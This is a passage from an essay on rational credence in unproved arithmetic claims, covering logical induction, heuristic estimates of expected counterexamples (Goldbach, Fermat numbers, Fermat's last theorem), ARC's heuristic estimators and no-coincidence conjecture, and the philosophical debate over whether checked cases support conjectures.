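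The Occam bounds strengthen this defence, because they allow a true claim to have a very low limiting price only if it takes some length to specify. If C is 1/1,000, for example, a true claim can have a limiting price below one in a billion only if κ(φ) is at least 20 bits. However, the theorem doesn't give a value for C.

A reasoner that is certain of H can't condition on its negation, so keeping some doubt is also useful. A logical inductor can condition on any sentence consistent with the base theory and remain a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. Someone who wants to know what would follow if PA were inconsistent, or who isn't sure which axioms to accept, may tolerate permanent doubt about H to have this ability.

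This seems a good defence against the demand for certainty about every true universal claim, but a weaker defence of any particular price. The impossibility result rules out becoming certain of every true Π1 sentence, but the rich trader can push the price of any one of them as close to 1 as we like. If a logical inductor gives H a limiting price of 0.1, that price results from its choice of traders and weights, and another computable reasoner with a coherent limit does better on H. The defence also assumes that coherence is worth having, since the incoherent test-and-trust rule does become certain of every true Π1 sentence.

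### What the limit implies for a given day

A more serious objection is that the criterion doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two computable sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. We could take a logical inductor, set every price to 0 for the first 10^100 days, and still have a logical inductor. When they say that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that P_n(ψ_n) is accurate for all sufficiently large n, with no limit on how large n may need to be.

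"Logical Induction" notes that pairing the nth sentence with the nth day is arbitrary. If the sentences ψ_n form a quickly computable list of theorems, so do the sentences ψ_(n²), and the reasoner eventually becomes confident of those by day n too. So there is no fixed polynomial limit on how far ahead the reasoner can get, but there is also no limit on how long it may take to start.

For the construction with the pool, we can at least bound the total profit from pricing mistakes. The pool gains less than $1 and the rest of the pool loses at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before scaling. If it makes at least 10 cents on every share it buys, it buys fewer than 30 × 2^(k+b) shares. With k = 20 and b = 1, the limit is about 63 million shares. But even a short program may be the millionth trader on the list, and the bound then has more than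 300,000 digits. The bound also doesn't limit when the trader finds its last bargain, and it doesn't count sentences that are underpriced while the trader is waiting for a proof.

Solomonoff's prior has a similar weakness, since its bound on total doubt doesn't limit how late the last large doubt can occur. But the bound is much tighter. For a sequence with a 20-bit program, the reasoner's doubt can exceed 1/2 at most 27 times.

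The objection is stronger for universal claims than for their instances. Instances form long lists, and the criterion requires the prices along such a list to become accurate well before the proofs are found. But Goldbach's conjecture is a single sentence, so its price on any given day can be anything. If PA doesn't decide the conjecture, its price can also converge to any value strictly between 0 and 1.

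The same problem arises in a proposed use of logical induction. Levine (2026) suggests in *Math for AI Safety* that a program could rely on a logical inductor's price for "the other program cooperates" when it has to decide whether to cooperate before it can prove what the other program will do. The theorems about lists give it some reason to trust the later prices if it meets a long series of similar opponents whose choices eventually become known, but the criterion alone gives it no reason to trust the price on a particular day for a single decision.

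## Estimating how many counterexamples to expect

Number theorists often assess a conjecture by estimating how many counterexamples it should have. They treat each instance as a random event, estimate the chance that it fails, and add up these chances over all unchecked instances. A tiny total is a reason to believe the conjecture, and an infinite total is a reason to expect counterexamples.

The probability of at least one counterexample is at most the expected number of counterexamples (the union bound), so a tiny expected number supports the claim even if the instances depend on one another. An infinite expected number makes a counterexample certain only if the instances are independent.

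Nothing about a particular even number is random. The chances represent what a reasoner should guess about a calculation it hasn't done, so they don't apply to a coherent P.

### Goldbach's conjecture

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. There are about N/2 ways to split an even number N into two smaller numbers. If each part of a split is prime with probability about 1/ln N, independently of the other part, then the expected number of splits into two primes is

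N/(2 ln² N).

If the splits are also independent of one another, the chance that none of them works is

(1 − 1/ln² N)^(N/2) ≈ e^(−N/(2 ln² N)).

This falls faster than N^(−k) for every k, because N^(−k) equals e^(−k ln N) and N/(2 ln² N) eventually exceeds k ln N.

At N = 4 × 10^18, roughly where the computer checks end, ln N is about 42.8 and the expected number of ways to write N as a sum of two primes is about 1.1 × 10^15. The modelled chance that N has no such sum is therefore about 10^(−470,000,000,000,000). Including all larger even numbers increases this chance by a factor of only about 2,000. Almost all the modelled chance of a counterexample comes from small numbers, and once every even number up to 10,000 has been checked, the expected number of later counterexamples is below 10^−23.

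The two parts of a split aren't quite independent. If N is even and one part is an odd prime, the other part is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 also matters, so multiples of 6 have roughly twice as many splits as their even neighbours. For example, 102 has eight and 98 has three. These corrections change the count only by modest factors and don't affect the conclusion.

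A correction can also invalidate the estimate. The uncorrected calculation applies equally to odd N, and gives about 10^15 splits into two primes for an odd number near 4 × 10^18. But one part of any split of an odd number is even, and the only even prime is 2, so an odd number has at most one such split. For example, 27 has none, because 25 isn't prime. Nobody has found a fact that similarly limits the splits of even numbers, and the estimate for Goldbach's conjecture depends on there not being one.

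### Fermat numbers

The nth Fermat number is F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1. The numbers F_0 to F_4 are the primes 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. In 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that F_5 is 641 × 6,700,417, and nobody has found a prime Fermat number beyond F_4. The universal claim is that F_n is composite for every n ≥ 5.

In *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, Boklan and Conway (2016) sum the chances that F_n is prime, starting at n = 33 because mathematicians had already shown that F_5 to F_32 are composite. A simple estimate of each chance is 2/ln F_n, where the factor of 2 accounts for F_n being odd. Since ln F_n is about 2^n × ln 2, this is about 2.9/2^n. The expected number of Fermat primes from n = 33 onwards is then 2.9/2^32, or about 7 × 10^−10.

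Fermat numbers have special properties, though, that both raise and lower their chance of being prime. Every prime factor of F_n leaves remainder 1 on division by 2^(n+2), so F_33 has no prime factor below about 34 billion. That makes it more likely to be prime than a typical number of its size. But the primes that could divide a Fermat number seem to do so unusually often. A prime of the form k × 2^m + 1, with k odd, appears to divide some Fermat number with probability about 1/k. For 641, which is 5 × 2^7 + 1, that probability is about 1/5.

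Boklan and Conway argue that these effects nearly cancel and that F_n is prime with probability at most about 4/2^n. The expected number of new Fermat primes is then at most

4/2^33 + 4/2^34 + 4/2^35 + … = 4/2^32 = 1/2^30,

which is just under one billionth. To get 4/2^n, they compare the primes near F_n that leave remainder 1 on division by 2^(2n) with those that leave remainder 1 on division by 2^(n+2). The exponent 2n is partly a matter of judgement, and they acknowledge that a larger one would give a smaller bound. So the exact figure doesn't mean much, but it is reassuring that the cruder estimate comes out close to it.

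The same method gives the opposite result for Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2^p − 1 with p prime. The chance that such a number is prime is roughly proportional to 1/p, and the sum of 1/p over all primes is infinite. Number theorists therefore expect infinitely many Mersenne primes, and would doubt any claim that the largest known one is the last.

### Cubes and fourth powers

Fermat's last theorem states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on AI safety, estimate how many solutions to expect. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take a to be at least as large as b, so that a^n + b^n lies between a^n and 2a^n. There are a possible values of b. Of the a^n whole numbers in that range, about (2^(1/n)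 − 1)a are nth powers. If the sums are no more likely than other numbers in the range to be nth powers, the expected number of solutions for a given a is

a × (2^(1/n) − 1)a / a^n = (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2).

For n = 4 this is about 0.19/a², and the sum over a is finite. After allowing for small values of a, where the range contains no fourth power, Christiano and colleagues get a 2.8% chance of any solution. For n = 5 the chance is 0.14%, and for all higher exponents together it is 0.005%.

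They then refine the figure for n = 4. The only fourth power between 6^4 and 2 × 6^4 is 7^4, and 7^4 − 6^4 = 1,105 isn't a fourth power. Ruling out a = 6 lowers the chance of a solution from 2.8% to 2.3%. Multiplying any solution by 2, 3 and so on gives more solutions, so only those without a common factor need counting, which lowers the chance to 1.4%. Fourth powers are denser at the lower end of the range, which raises it to 1.7%, and they always leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of further cases raises the probability of no solution to 99.99%. In this case the corrections are small and the conclusion is right, since Andrew Wiles proved all of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s.

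For n = 3, the expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a. The sum over all a is infinite, so the model predicts infinitely many solutions, though only about three with a and b up to a million. There are actually none. Searching up to a million and finding none wouldn't have shown that the model was wrong, because the model gives that result a probability of about 5%.

The model fails because solutions for different values of a are closely related. If a³ + b³ = c³ and a is larger than b, then

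(b(a³ + c³))³ + (c(a³ − b³))³ = (a(b³ + c³))³,

so any solution would produce a larger one. Christiano and colleagues use a similar formula and report that a more careful analysis shows every large solution must come from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. This argument takes the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. Here the expected number of solutions is about 0.1/d for each d, which again has an infinite sum that grows very slowly. In 1988 Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

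95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Up to that value of d, the simple count gives about 1.3 solutions.

Both counts have the form of a constant divided by the size of the numbers, and nothing in them distinguishes the two cases, but the prediction was right for fourth powers and wrong for cubes. Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic equation as unusual and think a simple count that predicts a few solutions is typically right.

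### What the estimate leaves out

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. By chance, there may be more or fewer counterexamples than expected, or someone may find a connection that changes the estimate completely. The calculated probabilities account only for chance.

The figure of 10^(−470,000,000,000,000) isn't a sensible degree of doubt about Goldbach's conjecture. If a number theorist thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that some undiscovered structure produces a counterexample, her doubt should be about that large, and the model's figure is too small to affect it. She can't use the method to estimate how likely such structure is. She could look at how accurate similar estimates have been, but that is ordinary induction from a track record, with the usual difficulties.

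The track record is also hard to measure. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. It measures how often such arguments exist. We can't tell from it how often they are right, because the conjectures are unsolved.

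Even so, the method has a big practical advantage over the others, because a few lines of arithmetic immediately give a definite number for a single conjecture. By contrast, the probability a logical inductor assigns to a single conjecture can be anything on a given day. Christiano and colleagues point out that systems like logical inductors wouldn't raise their probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the standard estimate. They would first have to learn from other cases that such estimates are reliable.

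### Heuristic estimators

Number theorists use judgement to decide which connections to include, and Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm to do this. They start from the "presumption of independence", which means estimating the probability of "A and B" by multiplying the two probabilities until someone points out a connection between A and B. Terence Tao had stated essentially the same rule in 2012 and, according to Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), used it to argue for the ABC conjecture in number theory.

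A heuristic estimator, as they define it, is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a set of arguments and returns a probability that the statement is true. It can also take an expression for a number and estimate its value. Like a proof checker, it evaluates the arguments it is given without looking for new ones, but unlike a proof checker it always gives an answer, which later arguments can change.

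Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any proofs, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

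A reasoner that starts by presuming a universal claim's instances are independent will almost always give the claim probability 0, unless it has an argument that the instances quickly become nearly certain.

The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
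3. If there is a proof that X is at least 0, some corresponding argument keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change its estimates.
6. If no argument suggests that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

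Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they could state the fourth and sixth only informally. They haven't shown that the six are incompatible, but the obvious candidates fail. One candidate estimates a quantity as the midpoint between its best proven bounds. Suppose A and B are complicated expressions that each equal 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four combinations of values is correct, so the four probabilities should add up to 1, but the midpoint rule gives each of them 1/2.

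Another candidate works through a logical circuit gate by gate and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. In one small circuit, two of the gates share an input, so this assumption fails and the method estimates a 30/64 chance that the output is 1, when the true chance is 2/8. A more elaborate method tracks selected correlations, but it can return "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

They don't require every new argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof makes the estimate worse. Someone who selects arguments to mislead the estimator can usually succeed, much as the chooser in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* can by selecting proofs.

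The 2024 paper adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. One precise version of this requires the errors to average zero over a range of problems, even when weighted by simple features of those problems. The paper proves that a linear estimator meeting this standard is #P-hard to compute for one family of problems, estimating the average product of correlated normal variables. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle.

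The 2022 paper also asks whether a good estimator could be "sound", meaning that whenever arguments push a true statement's probability towards 0, some further argument can raise it again. For every true universal claim with checkable instances, there would then have to be an argument that failures become rare fast enough, so no such claim would be true purely by luck. Some estimators are sound for uninteresting reasons, for example because they never give probability 0 to anything they haven't seen disproved. The best candidate the paper gives for a true claim without such an argument is the consistency of a strong axiom system.

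### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an outrageous-looking coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, he would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a formal version of this principle for circuits in 2023, and Neyman published it in February 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

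A reversible circuit on 3n bits maps each 3n-bit string to a 3n-bit string, and no two inputs give the same output. Let P(C) be the claim that no input ending in n zeros makes circuit C produce an output ending in n zeros. This is a universal claim about the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs is a counterexample with probability about 2^−n. The expected number of counterexamples is then 2^n, and the chance of having none is about e^(−2^n), which is about 10^−445 for n = 10.

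Some circuits nevertheless satisfy P(C). One example is the circuit that flips every bit, since an input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n ones. As with the cubic equation, the count predicts many counterexamples and a simple fact about the structure rules them all out. The conjecture is that something of this kind is always available. It states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes in a reversible circuit C and an "advice" string π, such that:

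- for every C for which P(C) is true, there is a string π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no string π makes V accept.

The advice is supposed to point out the structure that makes P(C) plausible. It needn't prove P(C), and V will sometimes accept a circuit for which P(C) is false. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. There are only 2^n different cases to consider, the expected number of counterexamples among them is 1, and P(C) is true with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that satisfies P(C), and it may be unable to distinguish them from those that don't.

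If the second condition covered every circuit for which P(C) is false, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. NP = coNP would mean that every logical circuit that never outputs 1 has a short proof of that fact. The connection comes from turning any circuit D with n input bits into a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips every bit of z when D(x) = 0. An input with z all zeros keeps those zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so P holds for the new circuit exactly when D never outputs 1. In the discussion under the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman explains that 99% is much easier than 100% because V can reject typical random circuits and accept any circuit with suspicious structure. He also reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

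ARC wants the conjecture to be true because it hopes to explain why trained neural networks behave as they do, and to use those explanations to estimate the risk of rare failures. A working V would also be a step towards a heuristic estimator. Neyman writes that a refutation might lead ARC to change its research direction. A proof seems less likely, since he suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. To prove it, one would have to show that no circuit satisfies P purely by chance.

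The conjecture appears to have still been open in mid-2026. Neyman has reported experiments in which small reversible circuits that satisfied P had very obvious structure, but this is weak evidence about large ones. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) showed that a weak version implies much stronger ones under an extra assumption. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposed a version for random neural networks and found a condition under which such networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. The count of expected counterexamples requires this near-independence.

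The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports little progress on finding and describing the structure behind surprising behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure a potential "huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano still thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. A reasoner with limited computing power needs both to be true, because an argument it can't find won't correct its estimate.

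## Whether checked cases support a conjecture about all numbers

Estimates of the expected number of counterexamples rely on theory, such as the prime number theorem. A reasoner without such theory might know only that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18 is a sum of two primes. Inferring from these cases that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes would be enumerative induction, which some philosophers say has no force in arithmetic. Gottlob Frege gave the classic reason in 1884, which is that a number's position in the series affects its properties, whereas in ordinary inductions one place or moment is as good as another if the conditions are the same.

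### Baker's argument

Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, concluded that checked cases give no support at all to claims like Goldbach's conjecture. He later set out the argument in five steps in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024):

1. People can only check instances about "minute" numbers, meaning numbers that they can write in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents but without exponents on exponents.
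2. Infinitely many numbers are not minute, and nobody can ever sample them.
3. Size makes a difference to the properties of numbers and of sets of numbers.
4. Any sample of checked instances is therefore biased.
5. Enumerative induction in arithmetic therefore carries no weight.

Two comparisons illustrate the third step. No number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, counting repetitions, but 10^10 has twenty. About one number in 5.5 is prime near 250, compared with about one in 23 near 10^10.

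Baker objected that the numbers we check can't vary enough in size. He didn't think the infinity or variety of all the numbers was enough by itself to undermine the generalisation, because scientists also generalise over domains that may be infinite, and a varied sample can represent a varied domain.

Paseau (2021) reports in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* that some critics reply that physical samples are biased too, because everything we observe is close to us. Baker answers that distance from us isn't an objective property of a raven and that we have no prior reason to expect it to matter, whereas we know that size matters for numbers. This seems right, but it relies heavily on the third step. The examples above only compare minute numbers with larger minute numbers, and Baker now accepts that they don't show that minute numbers differ from the rest.

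### Three conjectures that failed late

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 up, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). He had checked every n up to 1,500. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails somewhere below e^832, or about 10^361. Lehman found the counterexample 906,180,359 in 1960, and Tanaka showed in 1980 that the smallest is 906,150,257.

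Franz Mertens made a related conjecture in 1897. Among the numbers up to n that are not divisible by any square above 1, let M(n) be the count with an even number of prime factors minus the count with an odd number. Mertens conjectured that M(n) always lies between −√n and √n for n above 1. M(n) stays within 0.6√n of zero for every n from 200 to 10^14. But in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that M(n) exceeds 1.06√n infinitely often, though nobody has found a specific counterexample.

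The third conjecture concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x, and the logarithmic integral li(x), which estimates π(x) by integrating 1/ln t up to x. The estimate is too high in every case anyone has computed. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to 10^12, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. The first known crossing is near 1.4 × 10^316.

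Early cases were misleading for much the same reason in all three conjectures. Each compares a running total with something that grows roughly like √n. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the total, measured on that scale, behaves like a constant plus a sum of infinitely many waves. The waves depend on ln n, so they slow down as n increases. The slowest completes a cycle each time n grows by a factor of about 1.56, so the first billion numbers cover only about 47 of its cycles.

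For Pólya's conjecture, the constant gives numbers with an odd number of prime factors a lead of about 0.68√n, and the conjecture fails only when enough waves line up to cancel this lead. For the primes, li(x) overestimates the number of primes up to x by about √x/ln x on average, which is 36,000 at x = 10^12. In units of √x/ln x, the largest wave has a height of 0.14, and even the twenty largest peaking together would not quite cancel the constant. Mertens's conjecture has no constant to cancel, but its largest wave has a height of only about 0.18, so it too fails only when many waves peak together.

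The bias towards small numbers is only part of the explanation. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994, under standard but unproved assumptions, that π(x) exceeds li(x) for only about 0.00000026 of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale. A million cases drawn uniformly at random from a very long stretch of that scale would have only about a 23% chance of including a counterexample, so a reasoner with a representative sample would probably have believed the conjecture too.

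The prime-counting example was also Baker's only candidate for a property that might hold for all minute numbers but fail for some larger number. If the Riemann hypothesis is false, the bound he used for the first crossing is too large to be minute. Baker now acknowledges William D'Alessandro's point that a 2010 result places a crossing only a little above 10^316, which is minute.

These failures are a biased sample of conjectures because they are famous for taking so long to fail. "Every odd number is prime or a square" holds up to 13 and fails at 15, too early to become famous. People also stop discussing conjectures that survive long checks and are then proved. And because the three failures share a mechanism, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Estimating how far to trust a check up to a million requires knowing what share of all the natural conjectures that passed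 such a check later failed. A list of failures can't provide that share, but it does show that conjectures can fail late without anyone designing them to.

### Which kind of size bias?

Paseau distinguishes three reasons for distrusting small cases. One sceptic thinks that larger instances are always better evidence than smaller ones. Another thinks that numbers below some bound are special, so instances above it are better evidence. The third objects only that a sample from a single range of sizes is unrepresentative. Suppose "small" means below 10^100, and someone checks ten billion numbers between 2 × 10^100 and 3 × 10^100. The first sceptic would have preferred numbers between 3 × 10^100 and 4 × 10^100, the second has no objection, and the third still wants a wider range of sizes.

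The first position conflicts with giving the universal claim a positive probability. If each instance is more doubtful than the one before, even after all the earlier ones have turned out true, the doubts add up to infinity and the claim has probability 0. If the claim has a positive probability, any instance that the reasoner doubts at all must be more doubtful than all but finitely many later ones.

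Paseau uses a similar calculation against the second position. Suppose the claim has probability 0.7, and checking all the small numbers would raise it to 0.701. The probability that the small numbers all conform is then 0.7/0.701, or about 0.9986. Divide the remaining numbers into consecutive blocks of the same size. At most 248 of these blocks can be more doubtful than the first, because with 249 of them the product of the probabilities would fall below 0.7. A counterexample is therefore likelier among the small numbers than in almost any other block, which is awkward for someone who distrusts small numbers as too easy a test. Paseau concludes that a sceptic about size should hold the third position, which treats no block as special.

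Paseau notes that the calculation also works if the blocks have different sizes. This seems to help the sceptic more than Paseau allows, because the doubts must eventually shrink, but the calculation doesn't determine where. If each block extends to numbers with ten times as many digits as the last, 248 doubtful blocks reach far beyond any number that anyone will ever check.

### A prior over the first counterexample

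Suppose a reasoner gives a universal claim probability 1/2. Let S(N) be the probability, if the claim is false, that its first counterexample is above N. After a successful check of every number up to N, the claim has probability

1/(1 + S(N)).

This is above 1/2 unless S(N) = 1. So a reasoner who thinks that the claim might be true, and that it might have failed by N, must count the check as some support. Bias in the sample can make the support tiny, but it doesn't justify Baker's conclusion that there is none.

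The increase in probability can be tiny. Suppose we group possible first counterexamples into levels by their number of digits. Level 1 contains numbers with up to 10 digits, level 2 those with 11 to 100, level 3 those with 101 to 1,000, and so on. Suppose also that the reasoner thinks the first counterexample, if there is one, is equally likely to be in any of the first 100 levels. A check up to 4 × 10^18 covers level 1 and a small part of level 2. Even if we count all of level 2 as checked, S(N) is 0.98, and the probability of the claim rises only from 0.5 to 0.505. With a million equally likely levels, it rises by half a millionth.

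For the check to give no support at all, infinitely many levels would have to be equally likely. This is the infinite lottery again, which Kolmogorov's axiom excludes. A reasoner who accepts the axiom and wants to allow for every level could give level k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), since these weights add up to 1. The first counterexample then lies beyond level k with probability 1/(k+1), and after checking k levels the reasoner gives the claim probability

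(k+1)/(k+2).

This is Haldane's formula for a law that starts at 1/2, except that k counts levels instead of instances. Checking all of level 1 gives a probability of 2/3, checking all of level 2 as well gives 3/4, and reaching 0.99 would require checking 98 levels. But level 2 contains almost 10^100 numbers, and the universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever reach even 3/4 by checking every case.

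The same check of Goldbach's conjecture can therefore leave very different amounts of doubt, depending on what the reasoner counts:

| What k counts | k after the check | Probability of the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | About 2 × 10^18 | 1 − 5 × 10^−19 |
| Digits | 18 | 0.95 |
| Levels | 1, and part of level 2 | Between 0.67 and 0.75 |

Counting digits seems about right for conjectures like Pólya's, where new information arrives with each increase in ln n. Pólya's 1,500 cases include every number of up to three digits, so counting digits gives a probability of 4/5, while counting every case separately gives more than 0.999. The conjecture turned out to be false, which makes 4/5 look much better.

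For other conjectures, small cases are the most likely to fail. Legendre's conjecture states that there is always a prime between N² and (N+1)². The prime number theorem suggests that there should be about N/ln N of them, or about 145 for N = 1,000, so a counterexample is most likely at small N. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes also tends to grow with the number, and someone who knows this should gain more confidence from the check of Goldbach's conjecture than someone who knows only that it succeeded. In contrast, small cases are the least likely to fail for the claim that no number is a sum of two positive cubes in three different ways, because larger numbers have more cubes below them. The first counterexample is 87,539,319.

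Theory can also put an upper limit on how large the first counterexample could be. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. An early bound for "sufficiently large" was 3^(3^15), which has nearly seven million digits. In 2013 Harald Helfgott completed a proof for all odd numbers above 10^27, and computers had already checked the smaller ones. This made S(N) equal to 0, and the checked cases became part of a proof.

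A reasoner whose prior is based on program length, like Solomonoff's, may soon become confident of a simple universal claim and then learn almost nothing from the next trillion instances. Suppose a 20-bit program prints 1s forever, and a 50-bit program prints 1s except for a single 0 at position 10^(10^10). The second sequence has about a billionth of the first one's prior weight, but no feasible amount of checking can rule it out. There are many such sequences, because enormous numbers can have short descriptions. As N grows, the total weight of those whose first 0 comes after position N falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to 0.

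### Small numbers as hard tests

Baker still thinks that the sample of checked cases is biased, but he now argues that the bias strengthens the evidence. He compares the conjecture to a claim about the limits of human endurance. A thousand professional athletes are not representative of humanity, but they test that claim more severely than a thousand people chosen at random.

According to Baker, the numbers up to 1,000 correspond to the athletes. They include the smallest examples of most properties mathematicians care about, and general claims often fail at such boundaries. Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2, the smallest even number and the only even prime. Rare combinations of properties also tend to occur early. For example, the only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144. If a large number would violate a conjecture because of some important property,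 a number below 1,000 probably has the same property.

This is a good reason to expect small counterexamples when a conjecture would fail because of an individual number's properties. It has little bearing on Pólya's conjecture, which failed because a running total drifted, not because 906,150,257 is unusual. Baker rightly replies that evidence can support a false conjecture, but the example still shows that small numbers are not a severe test of every kind of claim. He does allow exceptions, such as the claim that all perfect numbers (those equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) are even. Only three numbers up to 1,000 are perfect, so checking that far hardly tests the claim.

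Baker also points out that mathematicians usually check the first thousand numbers instead of a thousand random numbers below a million, even when the larger ones would be easy to check. This is weak evidence for his view, since starting from the beginning is the obvious method and also finds the smallest counterexample.

James Franklin gave a better argument from practice in 1987. Mathematicians have to decide which conjectures are worth trying to prove, and if some choices are better than others, the evidence must support some unproved conjectures better than others. Baker gives the example of two equally attractive conjectures, one checked up to 1,000 and the other for only a handful of numbers, where it would be strange to spend a year trying to prove the second. Franklin was replying to the traditional view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods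 in Mathematics*, that mathematics ideally has no room for anything except proof.

In the calculation above, the check raises the conjecture's probability by ruling out an early counterexample. A sceptic could object that this is all the check does, but it is enough to make the conjecture more probable. Franklin's argument therefore seems enough to show that checked cases give some support. It doesn't show that they give much, since even a small difference could decide which of two similar conjectures to work on.

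### Evidence for the axioms

Checking cases could also support the axioms that mathematicians use in proofs. Nobody has derived a contradiction from the standard axioms of set theory in more than a century, and some philosophers treat this as evidence that the axioms are consistent. But all the proofs that anyone has examined are short, just as all the numbers that anyone has checked are small. Paseau thinks this is less of a worry for proofs, because one can number them in many arbitrary ways, and it isn't clear that a proof's length matters as a number's size does. Length can matter in some cases, though. Suppose a program halts only after a very long time, and someone adds to PA the false axiom that it never halts. The shortest proof of a contradiction may then be extremely long.

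The axioms that a proof uses may matter more than its length. Someone who distrusts the axiom of infinity could put all the proofs that need it after all those that don't. Even infinitely many harmless proofs that don't need the axiom would then give little evidence about the proofs that do.

Walsh (2013), in *Empiricism, Probability, and Knowledge of Arithmetic*, a talk on the view that he defended in a 2014 paper, argues that confirmation can extend arithmetical knowledge just as proof can. One of his examples is Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms from which one can calculate every sum and product but which doesn't include induction. A person might first learn from experience that 7 + 5 = 12 and similar facts, and then come to accept these axioms because they fit. Another is induction itself. Let e be the claim that 0 has some property G and that n + 1 has it whenever n does, and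 let h be the claim that every number has G. Robinson arithmetic doesn't always allow one to prove h from e. But h implies e, so given Robinson arithmetic, the probability of h after learning e is

P(h)/P(e),

which is higher than P(h) if P(h) is positive and P(e) is below 1. Walsh concludes that someone who is justified in believing e may infer h. The difficulty is that a higher probability need not be a high one. If P(h) = 0.01 and P(e) = 0.5, then h rises only to 0.02.

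The first example works because the reasoner doesn't yet accept the axioms, so even a coherent P can leave 7 + 5 = 12 uncertain. But once a coherent reasoner accepts the axioms, checking even numbers can't confirm Goldbach's conjecture, because Robinson arithmetic already proves every true instance. So Walsh's account may explain how someone comes to believe the axioms, but Baker's dispute requires a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient.

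Walsh also has to explain how anyone could know the probabilities. Under the Gaifman condition, a reasoner who is nearly certain of Robinson arithmetic must be nearly certain of every arithmetical truth, so these probabilities are as hard to know as arithmetical truth. Walsh therefore rejects the condition, arguing that we are committed only to rules that protect us from a set of bets that is certain to lose.

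A bookmaker can't enforce the condition with finitely many bets. Suppose a reasoner gives every instance of a universal claim probability 1 but the claim itself only 1/2. It sells a $1 ticket on the claim for 50 cents and buys $1 tickets on the first n instances for $1 each. If the claim is false but its first counterexample comes after the nth instance, the reasoner ends up 50 cents ahead. Only a bookmaker who could sell tickets on all the instances could guarantee that the reasoner loses money. Walsh's answer seems reasonable for bookmakers who can make only finitely many bets.

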